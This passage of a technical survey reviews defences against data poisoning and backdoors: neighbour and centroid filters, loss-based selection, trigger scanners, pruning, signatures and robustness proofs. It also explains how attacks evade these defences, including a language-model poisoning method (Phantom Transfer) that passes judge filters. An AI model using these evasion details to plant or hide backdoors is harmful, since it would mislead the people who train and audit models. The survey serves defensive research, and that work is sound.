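Several methods with names like this one don't address poisoning at all. They protect a finished model against altered inputs, an attack in which the weights $\theta$ are fixed and the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to one input $x$ with true label $y$:

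$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

A poisoner instead changes $\theta$ through the training data, and the input that the model later gets wrong may be an untouched photograph.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Active Learning*, studied only altered test inputs and did not tamper with the pool or the labels. Models from ordinary active learning classified fewer than 0.2% of the altered inputs correctly. Training on adversarial examples raised this to between 2% and 64%, depending on the data, the network and the selection rule. None of the existing acquisition functions they tested beat random choice on this measure. They therefore designed density-based robust sampling, which picks a set of images whose entropies are distributed like those of the whole pool. It beat random choice by up to about four percentage points.

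*Robust Active Learning (RoAL)* (Fajri, Pei and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training models to resist altered images, and measures its success by accuracy on altered test images. It could be mistaken for a defence against poisoning because it describes an attacker who alters the unlabelled pool, but in its experiments the altered images are given correct labels and used for training. The method varies the type of alteration from round to round and penalises large changes to weights that mattered in earlier rounds, so that the model doesn't forget how to resist earlier types. It was not tested against false labels, targeted poison or backdoors. It also selects images by uncertainty sampling, which Zhi and colleagues exploited to plant a backdoor.

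Training a model to handle altered test images can also help it resist poison, as robust training did against Double-Cross. But a high score on those images is no evidence that the model resists poison.

### Filtering by nearest neighbours

A feature collision is easy to see in feature space, where an image labelled "ship" may lie among images of frogs. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) based a filter on this in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*.

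The user runs every labelled image through the extractor. For each image, the filter finds the $k$ other images with the closest features and counts their labels. If the image's own label isn't the most common among them, or tied for most common, the user leaves the image out of training. This requires no trusted labels, but it assumes that most labels are correct.

Suppose a project has 50 labelled images in each of ten classes, and an attacker has poisoned five of the ship images so that they surround one frog photograph. In the worst case for the defender, the five are closer to each other than to any frog. With $k = 50$, the neighbours of each poisoned ship are the other four and up to 46 frogs, so "frog" wins by 46 to 4 and the filter removes the ship. With $k = 5$, "ship" wins by 4 to 1, and all five stay.

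In general, each of $n$ poisoned images has $n - 1$ companions, so the frogs outvote them when

$$k - (n-1) > n-1, \quad \text{or} \quad k > 2(n-1)$$

Peri and colleagues give the slightly stricter rule $k > 2n$. Because the user doesn't know $n$, Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of a class. If $k$ is too large, the defence can remove genuine images. A genuine frog has only 49 other frogs as possible neighbours, so once $k$ reaches 99, the 50 images of another class could outvote them. If poisoned ships outnumber frogs, no value of $k$ will remove a tight cluster of them.

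Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem, which matters in active learning because uncertainty sampling doesn't keep classes the same size. The filter became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Duplicating that class's images until it was as large as the others solved this.

Like the example above, the main test used 500 images, five of them poisoned by the convex polytope attack, and $k = 50$. Across 102 sets of poisoned images and eight network designs, the filter removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones, or about 21 images per project. Accuracy was 93.9%. Using an adversarially trained extractor instead of a filter stopped 98.6% of the attacks, but accuracy fell to 85%.

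These conditions favoured the filter. The extractor had been trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same ten classes, so its features formed neat clusters. A public extractor applied to images unlike its training data would probably produce looser clusters, causing the filter to discard more clean images. The attacker also did not try to evade the filter.

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes a variant for poison that sits in a tight cluster. It takes one vote among the nearest $k$ neighbours and another among the nearest $2k$, and flags an image if the two votes differ. In the example, the nearest five neighbours vote "ship" and the nearest ten vote "frog", so the variant catches the poison that Deep k-NN missed at $k = 5$. At $k = 10$, both votes are "frog", and the variant misses the poison because it doesn't compare the votes with the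 image's own label.

Deep k-NN should also remove most of the poison in Müller and Böttinger's attack, since most labels at the collision point are in a minority. But a user who had used all 500 labels on poison would then have little more than the 20 seeds left.

### Filtering by distance from the class average

An even simpler filter removes a fixed fraction of the images, those whose features are farthest from their class's average. Peri and colleagues compared it with Deep k-NN in the same test, where this filter removed 509 of the 510 poisoned images.

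The fraction of images the filter was set to remove explains much of that success. The filter removed 9.1% of the clean images, the share it would remove by taking five images from every class of 50. Those would be 45 of the 495 clean images, all from the nine clean classes, and exactly the five poisoned images from the ships. If the attacker had planted ten, at least five would have remained. Against feature collisions in the full dataset, the filter removed 1% of each class, or about 50 images, and found only half of the 50 poisoned ones.

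With few labels, the poison also moves the average. Suppose a class has $m$ clean images whose features are all at one point and $n$ poisoned images at a distance $D$ from it. The average then lies at

$$\frac{n}{m+n}\,D$$

from the clean images. With 45 clean and five poisoned images, the clean ones are $0.1D$ from the average and the poisoned ones $0.9D$, so the filter can easily tell them apart. With 25 of each, both are at $0.5D$ and it can't. An attacker who knows about this filter therefore has a simple response, which is to plant more poison in one class. Filters like this also remove useful unusual examples, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues warned.

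### Filters that use verified examples

In newer tests, Deep k-NN missed most of the poisoned images when the attacker changed them only slightly. *SAGE* compares Deep k-NN with a filter that learns from a few confirmed cases of poisoning. The table gives the results for the Bullseye Polytope attack on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, 20 trials per row and an attacker who knew the victim's feature extractor.

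| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Attack success, no filter | Poison removed by Deep k-NN | Attack success, Deep k-NN | Poison removed by the new filter | Attack success, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 65 | 20% | 500 | 0% |
| 16 | 100% | 176 | 0% | 496 | 0% |
| 22 | 95% | 219 | 10% | 500 | 0% |

Deep k-NN found more of the poisoned images as the permitted change grew, possibly because slightly altered images keep features close to those of their own class, so their neighbours still agree with the label. Even so, removing only 65 of the 500 poisoned images cut the attack's success from 100% to 20%. Deep k-NN finds the poisoned images whose features lie deepest among the target's class, and these may account for most of the attack's effect.

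The new filter uses 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two that an expert has confirmed as poison. For every other image, it calculates

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s(z, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s(z, z_j)}}$$

Here $s(z, z_j)$ is the similarity between the image's features and those of verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poison and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. The user discards the image if $\hat g$ is at least 0.5. A separate extractor, trained on CIFAR-100, computes the features.

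Against three attacks on single targets, the filter removed at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and held attack success to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but these made up at most 1% of the dataset. The filter was less effective against backdoors. It cut the success rate of one clean-label backdoor from 91% to 13%, but three others still worked between 27% and 46% of the time.

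Labelling the 22 images the filter needs is manageable, but two of them must be known poisoned examples. If 25 of 500 images are poisoned, an inspector who never makes a mistake will need to check about 40 on average to find two. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poison that altered images without changing their labels. At that rate, finding two would take nearly 300 checks. The filter is therefore most useful to somebody who has already discovered an attack and wants to remove the remaining poison.

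Many other defences need a set of 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 images, all verified as clean, and a single poisoned image among 100 was enough to ruin one of these defences. Defences that need no verified images often discard too much data. EPIC, for example, removed about 40% of the data when the victim trained a network from scratch, yet found fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned images. In a project with 500 labels, removing 40% would discard 200 of them.

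Nobody has tested the new filter against an attacker trying to evade it. Such an attacker might make the poisoned images less alike, so that two confirmed examples would be little help in identifying the others.

### Choosing among labels that may be wrong

False labels need a different approach. People who train on only part of a labelled dataset often keep the examples with the largest loss, since the model seems to have the most to learn from them. This makes the problem worse because, as Horváth and colleagues point out, mislabelled examples often have the largest losses.

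They proved when this backfires. Let $A$ be the probability that a random mislabelled example scores higher than a random correct one, and suppose the user keeps the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$. If

$$A \ge 1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

the examples kept are at least as contaminated as a random choice would be on average. For a user who keeps a quarter, the threshold is 0.8125. In their main test on CIFAR-10, every loss-based score they measured was above 0.92.

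The alternative trains three small networks briefly on the doubtful data. Each network ranks all the examples by loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and an example with mean rank $\bar\rho$ gets the score $\bar\rho(1 - \bar\rho)$. A mislabelled example with a high loss on all three networks might have a mean rank of 0.95 and score about 0.05. An example with a mean rank of 0.5 gets the highest possible score, 0.25. Keeping the highest-scoring examples therefore drops the very easy ones as well as the suspicious ones.

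For the test in the table, the quarter of CIFAR-10 examples with the largest gradients were given false labels, and then a quarter of the data was kept.

| Examples kept | Wrong labels among them | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 74.7% |
| Largest prediction error (EL2N) | 87% | 9.4% |
| Labels the networks fit most comfortably (AUM) | 0.1% | 79.7% |
| Highest rank score | 4% | 85.9% |

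AUM kept almost no wrong labels, but it gave the network mostly easy images to learn from. The rank score let more wrong labels through but still did better here. However, it did worse than AUM on labels from real people, 40% of which were wrong (66.8% against 76.9%), and scored 1.4 percentage points lower than random choice on clean CIFAR-10 data.

The rank score requires no trusted labels. Horváth and colleagues tried one simple form of evasion, in which they gave false labels to the images on which a similar network's predictions were least stable during training. The rank score was still the best of the rules they compared. An attacker who tuned the false labels against the three networks might do better, but they didn't test that.

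For active learning, the bigger limitation is that the score needs a label to compute the loss, so it can't help choose examples from an unlabelled pool. It could only filter examples after they have been labelled. A clean-label attack also leaves no obvious signal for the score to detect. A filter that keeps a quarter of the labels leaves plenty from a set of 50,000 but only 125 from a set of 500.

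### Poison that survives filtering

All these filters assume that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned training data for language models. The poisoned examples are very hard to identify, even for someone who knows how they were made.

Researchers told one language model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. Other models fine-tuned on it still came to name the subject when asked for their favourite country or president. The effect carried over between models from different companies.

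The paper lists 11 defences that failed to stop the attack, but one was a control that removed a random 10% of the data. The others included checks for unusual word frequencies, filters based on features, and a language-model judge that was given the subject and the method. None of the word-frequency or judge filters found more than 6% of the poison. In another defence, a language model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject after training on the filtered data.

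| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Rewriting every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

The judge's task was harder than these figures suggest, because the attacker had in effect prepared for this defence by using the same language model to screen out suspicious answers. Rewriting weakened the attack in most cases, and on a smaller model it cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the Stalin version completely on that model but not the other three.

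This result applies only partly to classifiers trained on a few hundred labels. The attacker's model wrote every answer, and the main tests used only poisoned training data. In smaller tests, success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of examples, and open-ended requests worked much better than those with only a few reasonable answers. Draganov and colleagues suspect that subtle word choices transmit the preference. An annotator who picks one of ten class names has no wording to choose, and the attacker doesn't write the label. The result applies more directly to projects that fine-tune a language model on free-text answers from an outside supplier or another model. These projects can't assume that a dataset is safe because every example looks harmless, even to a judge told what to look for.

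## Tests of inspecting and repairing a pre-trained model

A user who distrusts a downloaded model has to examine or alter it. Researchers have tried reconstructing the trigger, removing the parts of the network that may hold the backdoor, and retraining on trusted examples. Most tests of these methods gave the defender thousands of clean images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Transfer Learning* that almost all existing defences assume the user can train the whole model, whereas people who rely on transfer learning can often train only the last few layers.

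### Reconstructing the trigger

In a classifier with a backdoor, one small pattern is enough to move images of every other class into the attacker's class. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) based their scanner, *Neural Cleanse*, on this. For each class $y$ in turn, it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

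$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y,\, F((1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $F$ is the classifier and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term falls as more of the altered images end up in class $y$, and the second penalises large masks. The scanner adjusts $\lambda$ so that adding the pattern puts over 99% of the clean images in class $y$.

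This gives one mask size $s_y$ per class. If $\tilde s$ is the median size and $D$ the median distance from it, the anomaly index of a class is

$$\frac{|s_y - \tilde s|}{1.4826\, D}$$

The scanner flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2. Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 105. The median is 82.5 and $D$ is 12.5, so the smallest mask has an index of 3.8 and the next smallest has an index of 1.2. The scanner therefore flags only the class with the smallest mask.

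With two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so both indices are always 0.67. The standard rule can therefore never flag a classifier with only two classes, such as tumour and no tumour.

In the original tests, all six models with backdoors had an index above 3, and their clean versions were below 2. The scanner also flagged some harmless classes in two of the infected models, including 23 in a face model with 1,283 classes.

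To repair a model, Wang and colleagues put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the images in a clean training sample, kept the correct labels and retrained the model for one pass through the sample. They compared this with retraining on clean images alone.

| Model | Clean images | Attack success before | Retrained with reconstructed trigger | Retrained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
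| Handwritten digits | 6,000 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | About 3,500 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | About 37,600 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 5,850 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces, square trigger added to a finished model | About 262,000 | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces, watermark trigger added to a finished model | About 262,000 | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

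Retraining on clean images alone hardly affected the first four backdoors, which the attacker had planted through poisoned training data. The repair lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs. Clean retraining lowered it by 4.5 points there, so the loss probably came from the retraining rather than the trigger. Wang and colleagues say the amount of data made little difference, but even their smallest set was seven times as large as the labelled set in a 500-label project.

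They also found that, on traffic signs, the scanner stopped working when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors. Later attacks also evaded the scanner. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) put separate triggers in up to three channels of an image, and the scanner missed them on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) built the backdoor into the network's design, and the scanner found no infected class.

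Trigger reconstruction can also find triggers that nobody planted. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), it reconstructed a pattern for CIFAR-10's aeroplane class that looked like an aeroplane. Adding an aeroplane to an image is likely to make a classifier predict "aeroplane" even if the classifier has no backdoor.

### Scanning an extractor without classes

Neural Cleanse scans a model class by class. An extractor has no classes, so Neural Cleanse can only scan a classifier built on it. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this on an extractor whose backdoor targeted the house number 1. Neural Cleanse flagged a house-number classifier built on the extractor, with an anomaly index of 2.18. It did not flag classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects built on the same extractor, which had indices of 1.49 and 1.23.

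Their own scanner, DECREE, works on the features directly. In an extractor with a backdoor, the average cosine similarity between random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it, because every triggered image had almost the same features. In a clean extractor, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for the smallest mask $a$, with a pattern $t$, that makes all images look nearly the same to the extractor $f$:

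$$\min_{a,\,t} \; \lVert a \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } s\big(f(x_i'), f(x_j')\big) > 0.99, \qquad x' = (1-a) \odot x + a \odot t$$

DECREE divides the mask's size by the largest possible for an image of those dimensions, and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. It doesn't need labels or knowledge of the attacker's target, so a user could run it on images from their own pool. A scan took about 20 seconds.

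Feng and colleagues' detector caught 330 of 333 extractors with backdoors and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. Most of the backdoors came from *BadEncoder*'s published code, and they kept only those that worked at least 99% of the time, which are probably the easiest to find.

They also varied the number of images, using small pictures with 3,072 colour values each.

| Images used | Mask size | Mask size divided by 3,072 |
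|---|---|---|
| 50 | 105.2 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 106.6 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 114.0 | 0.037 |

All three results are far below 0.1, so 50 unlabelled images were enough to detect these backdoors. But the table covers only backdoored extractors. A small set of images is easier to make alike, so the masks for clean extractors might shrink too and cause more false alarms. Feng and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens.

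An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the extractor to keep triggered images somewhat apart. This raised the score to 0.14, which passes the scan, but reduced attack success from 99.7% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues take the drop as a sign that DECREE is robust, but a backdoor with that success rate is still dangerous. DECREE also missed an attack called CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image.

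### Removing inactive units

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. They had noticed that triggered inputs often activate units of the network that clean inputs leave inactive. Their method, *Fine-Pruning*, runs clean examples through the model and records the average activity of each unit in the last convolutional layer. It removes units, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls below a set limit, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean examples.

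Fine-tuning alone can fail to remove a backdoor because a typical unit computes $a = \max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$. If $w \cdot x + b$ is negative for every clean example, the unit's output and its gradient are zero, so training never changes $w$ or $b$ and the backdoor remains.

| Task | Attack success, no defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
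| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On faces, fine-tuning was enough by itself, so inactive units can't be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues then attacked their own defence. Their attacker prunes the model first, trains the backdoor into the remaining units, and puts the removed units back as decoys. Pruning alone removed mostly decoys, and in face recognition it did not disable the backdoor until accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning still helped, because clean examples now activated the units that held the backdoor. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced attack success to zero on face and speech recognition and to 36.6% on traffic signs.

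With few clean images, pruning may also remove useful units. If a detail appears in 2% of the pictures of a class, a sample of 50 pictures will miss it 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$), and a unit that responds only to that detail will look useless.

### What repair costs with 500 clean images

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran defences on models with no backdoor, which shows how much accuracy a user can lose by repairing a clean model as a precaution. Fine-Pruning lowered such a model's accuracy by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. The datasets they used have 50,000 training images, so 1% is 500.

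To weigh the cost against the benefit, let $\pi$ be the probability that the model has a backdoor, $q$ the share of inputs that carry the trigger, and $d$ the amount by which repair lowers attack success. If a triggered error does $W$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, repair is worthwhile roughly when

$$\pi\, q\, d\, W > c$$

where $c$ is the loss of accuracy. Suppose the user thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor and that one input in a thousand would carry the trigger, and that repair cuts attack success by 90 points. With 500 clean images, $c$ is 0.0379 and $W$ has to be above about 4,200. With 50,000, it only has to be above about 310. Pruning as a precaution might make sense for a lock that recognises faces, but hardly for a program that sorts holiday photographs. The calculation also favours the small sample, since 500 images may remove less of the backdoor than 50,000 would.

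*TARE* also gives reasons to distrust published figures for how much accuracy a model loses to a defence. Three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark, come with a training setting that never reduces the learning rate, which leaves the attacked model less accurate than it should be. Fine-tuning then raises its accuracy, so a paper can report that the defence caused no loss. For a model with no backdoor, three common defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the setting supplied for one of these attacks, WaNet, but lowered it by 0.78 points under the ordinary setting.

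How well a backdoor can be removed also depends on the set-up. In BackdoorBench's set-up, fine-tuning cut the success rate of a standard patch backdoor to 5% or less in all 11 models. In Xu, Xu and Zhu's own set-up, the same fine-tuning settings did so in only one of eight models, and the trigger still worked 37% of the time on average.

### Newer repair methods

Some newer methods use few clean examples. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) builds one model from parts of several, on the theory that different attackers' backdoors won't survive the mixing. By default, it uses 50 clean examples per class to choose among the possible combinations, or 500 for CIFAR-10. When it combined two CIFAR-10 models with different backdoors, both triggers' success rates fell from at least 98% to about 10%, which is chance level, and accuracy fell from about 96% to 94%. Averaging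 the two models' weights was just as effective against the triggers and kept accuracy at 96%.

The method did worse on text. In one set of tests on film reviews, with 100 clean examples in total, triggers still worked 23% to 50% of the time. The method also needs at least two models that are already compatible.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports nearly the same results whatever share of the clean data the defense used. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the defense cut the success rate of a patch backdoor from around 90% to below 1% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. But on another network, with a trigger blended into the whole image, accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. An average over attacks would hide this loss from a user who can't know which attack they face.

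Zhang and colleagues designed their method, T-Core, for users who have no verified data. It picks a few examples per class that look trustworthy based on how the network's layers represent them, then gradually adds more. It uses these examples to identify which parts of the extractor to trust, and trains a clean model from those parts. They report that T-Core outperformed all 14 defences they compared it with, across five attacks on extractors and seven on labelled data.

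The hardest published test of repair is probably Jin and colleagues' attack, in which the backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. They applied several defences to satellite-image models, then fine-tuned the models again on clean data, as a user would to adapt a model or restore lost accuracy.

| Defence | Attack success after the defence | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
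| None | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| Pruning the published model | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Pruning the user's fine-tuned model | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC on the published model, clean reference | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC on the published model, pruned reference | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MARTINI | 99.9% | 81.5% |

The low figures for the published model after a defence are little evidence that the defence worked, because the backdoor was already inactive. Pruning the fine-tuned model reduced its accuracy from 93% to 62%, and the training that restored the accuracy also restored much of the backdoor. MIMIC trains the suspect extractor to imitate a reference extractor. It worked best with a reference known to be clean, but a user who has one could use it in place of the suspect extractor. MARTINI, which like Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, failed almost completely.

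The exception was CLIP-Inspector, the scanner that had caught all five CLIP models. It also repaired them, leaving attack success at 2.2% and accuracy at 95.1%. It works only on CLIP, and Jin and colleagues don't report how often it flags clean models. They fine-tuned on thousands of labelled images, so it is also unclear how well any of the repairs would work with 500.

### Why a clean scan of an inactive backdoor is weak evidence

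A scanner tests a model's current behaviour, but fine-tuning will change the model before the user runs it. A clean result should reassure the user less if the scanner often misses the kind of backdoor they are worried about.

Suppose 1% of the extractors on a website have backdoors. Using DECREE's results, a scan misses about 0.9% of active backdoors and passes 98.2% of clean extractors. The probability that an extractor has an active backdoor after it has passed is

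$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.009}{0.01 \times 0.009 + 0.99 \times 0.982} \approx 0.01\%$$

which is a hundred times lower than before. If all the backdoors are of a kind that the scanner never catches, 0.009 becomes 1 and the answer is 1.02%, so the clean scan has told the user almost nothing. DECREE and Neural Cleanse were the two scanners that missed all five of Jin and colleagues' hidden backdoors. Five models are too few to show that they always would, since a scanner that catches 45% of such backdoors would still miss five in a row about one time in 20.

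Scanning again after fine-tuning hardly helped. DECREE again detected none of the five models. Neural Cleanse flagged one, but did not rank the attacker's class among the five most suspicious. Both scanners probably failed because they look for a small mask, while this trigger changes the whole image very slightly.

Like fine-tuning, compressing a model can activate a backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that becomes active when the user compresses the model by storing its weights with fewer digits, a common step before running it on a phone. Neural Cleanse rated the uncompressed models clean, and it also missed most of the backdoors after compression. A user who scans a model should therefore scan the exact version they will run, but a clean result doesn't prove that version is safe.

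### Checking where the file came from

A user can also check where a model came from. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a private key. The user's computer calculates the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature using the publisher's public key.

A valid signature shows that whoever held the signing key signed this exact file, but not that the model is safe. Zhang and colleagues list three ways a backdoor can get into a published extractor, and a signature helps against only one.

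| Source of the backdoor | Effect of checking the original publisher's signature |
|---|---|
| A dishonest publisher | None, because the publisher signs the altered model |
| Someone who alters a clean model and uploads it again | The check fails, because the file has changed |
| Someone who poisons the pre-training data | None, because an honest publisher signs the model without knowing |

Even in the second case, the user must get the public key from a source other than the suspicious download. An attacker can sign a tampered copy with their own key, under a name that resembles the publisher's, and the signature will be valid for that key. A bare hash on the download page offers less protection, since an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. Anyone who steals the publisher's private key can also make signatures that look genuine.

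Publishers can also sign a record of the training data, the code and the model that they started from. The signature makes the record harder to change later, but doesn't guarantee that it was accurate. Fine-tuning or compressing a signed model produces a new file that the old signature doesn't cover, so a user who downloads an adapted version needs a signed record of each step back to the original.

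Even so, these checks take seconds, need no clean labels and don't reduce accuracy. If a publisher later announces that a version was compromised, a user who kept the hash can tell whether they built on it.

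## Proofs about learning from poisoned data

Unlike the tests of defences above, a proof can cover every attack within a stated limit, such as "at most ten false labels". But its guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the data, the learner and the attacker are true. A project with 500 labels and a downloaded feature extractor can't meet the assumptions of most published proofs.

### False labels in a stream

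*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies active learning on a stream of examples in which an attacker can falsify some labels. The learner starts with a set of candidate binary classifiers. It requests a label only when the remaining candidates disagree about an example, because otherwise the label couldn't favour one candidate over another. At checkpoints, it eliminates every candidate whose error rate exceeds the current lowest by more than a threshold.

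In the standard version of this method, RobustCAL, the threshold shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, which is dangerous if some labels are false. Suppose the best candidate and a rival disagree on 10% of examples, and the best candidate is right on 60% of those. Its error rate is then 2 percentage points lower than the rival's. If an attacker shifts the label probabilities by 12.5 percentage points, the best candidate will seem right on only 47.5% of those examples, and its error rate will look 0.5 points higher. With enough examples, the learner will eliminate the best candidate.

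Chen, Du and Jamieson loosened the threshold by $\rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the share of examples on which the two candidates disagree. Corrupting one eighth of those examples can change the measured gap between the candidates by at most $2\rho/8 = \rho/4$, which is less than the $\rho/2$ allowed. In this example, the threshold loosens by 5 points, so the best candidate survives.

A looser threshold also keeps more bad candidates, which leads to more disagreements and more requests for labels. But it doesn't keep many. Let $R^*$ be the error rate of the best candidate and $\Delta$ the amount by which another candidate is worse. Wherever two candidates disagree, at least one is wrong, so $\rho \le \Delta + 2R^*$. Ignoring sampling error and corruption, a candidate survives only if

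$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta + 2R^*}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Delta \le 2R^*$$

If the best candidate has an error rate of 1%, no surviving candidate has an error rate above 3%. Corruption increases these numbers, but the number of labels needed for a stream of $n$ examples still grows roughly as $R^*n + \log n$, as it does without an attacker. An ordinary learner would need all $n$ labels to reach similar accuracy.

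This guarantee requires that, at every checkpoint, the total corruption so far is at most one eighth of the number of examples seen. An attacker can break this condition with only a few false labels by falsifying all the early ones and then stopping. The learner may then permanently eliminate the best candidate. A learner that labels everything would recover, because the early labels would become a shrinking share of its data.

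Chen, Du and Jamieson designed a second algorithm, CALruption, to handle early corruption. It never eliminates a candidate completely. When only poor-looking candidates disagree about an example, the learner still requests its label with a small probability, so it can discover an early mistake. The guarantee holds however the attacker distributes the false labels, and the number of extra labels grows roughly in proportion to the total corruption.

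However, CALruption's guarantee requires a much longer stream than the loosened RobustCAL's. To get within 10 percentage points of the best candidate, the theorem for CALruption requires about 74 million unlabelled examples, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, while the theorem for the loosened RobustCAL requires only 260, multiplied by a similar factor, if the best candidate's error rate is 5%. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so CALruption may need far fewer examples in practice, but nobody with a pool of ordinary size can rely on its guarantee. Both algorithms are also computationally inefficient, because they have to keep track of all the candidates.

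Chen, Du and Jamieson also measure corruption in a way that excludes a realistic attack. At each step, they count the largest change the attacker would make to the label probabilities of any possible example, whether or not that example arrives. An annotator who always mislabels one rare kind of spam but labels everything else honestly counts as fully corrupt at every step, which makes the guarantees too weak to be useful. The theorems also assume that the examples themselves come from the true source, so they don't cover planted images.

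### Predictions with a stated tolerance

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, allow the attacker to replace whole examples, including their labels, and to target a particular test input. For each input, their learner gives a prediction and a corruption level $\eta$. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker altered at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training data and some classifier in the learner's set makes no mistakes on clean data.

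Suppose a spam filter has 500 labelled emails. Among the classifiers that call a new email spam, the learner finds the one that makes the fewest mistakes on those 500. It then does the same among the classifiers that call the new email "not spam". Say the first makes 5 mistakes and the second makes 40. If the attacker altered at most 39 emails, the true classifier makes at most 39 mistakes, so it can't be one that calls the new email "not spam", because all of those make at least 40. The new email is therefore spam, and the learner reports $\eta = 39/500$, or 7.8%.

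This is stronger than a guarantee that poison couldn't have changed the prediction, because an unchanged prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every email "not spam" makes the same predictions under any attack but misclassifies all the spam.

Balcan and colleagues also proved that no learner can give this kind of guarantee for more inputs. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 20 of the 500 emails. An attacker can relabel 10 of those 20 so that each classifier makes 10 mistakes. The learner then can't tell from the data which classifier was right, so it can't be certain about any new email on which they disagree.

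How often the learner can be certain depends heavily on the number of features. For linear classifiers with nine features, evenly spread data and a very large dataset, the learner can still be certain about more than 80% of inputs when 1% of the data is poisoned. With the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 and only 500 labels, it could almost never be certain. A linear head with that many weights could fit all 500 labels whichever class it gave the new input, so the learner would have to abstain even without poisoning.

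The calculation can also be slow. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied the same quantity, the fewest training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits the resulting labels and misclassifies one test input. They proved that finding it is NP-complete, so probably no fast method works in every case. Their program finds upper and lower bounds instead. In one case, relabelling two of about 1,400 handwritten digits was enough to allow a 0 to be classified as a 4.

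On 11 of their 15 datasets, however, the average lower bound was less than one label, which guarantees almost nothing. The upper bounds show only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may not find it. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels their program had picked for the digits and retrained, the attack succeeded only 17% of the time.

### Why the saving in labels needs little corruption

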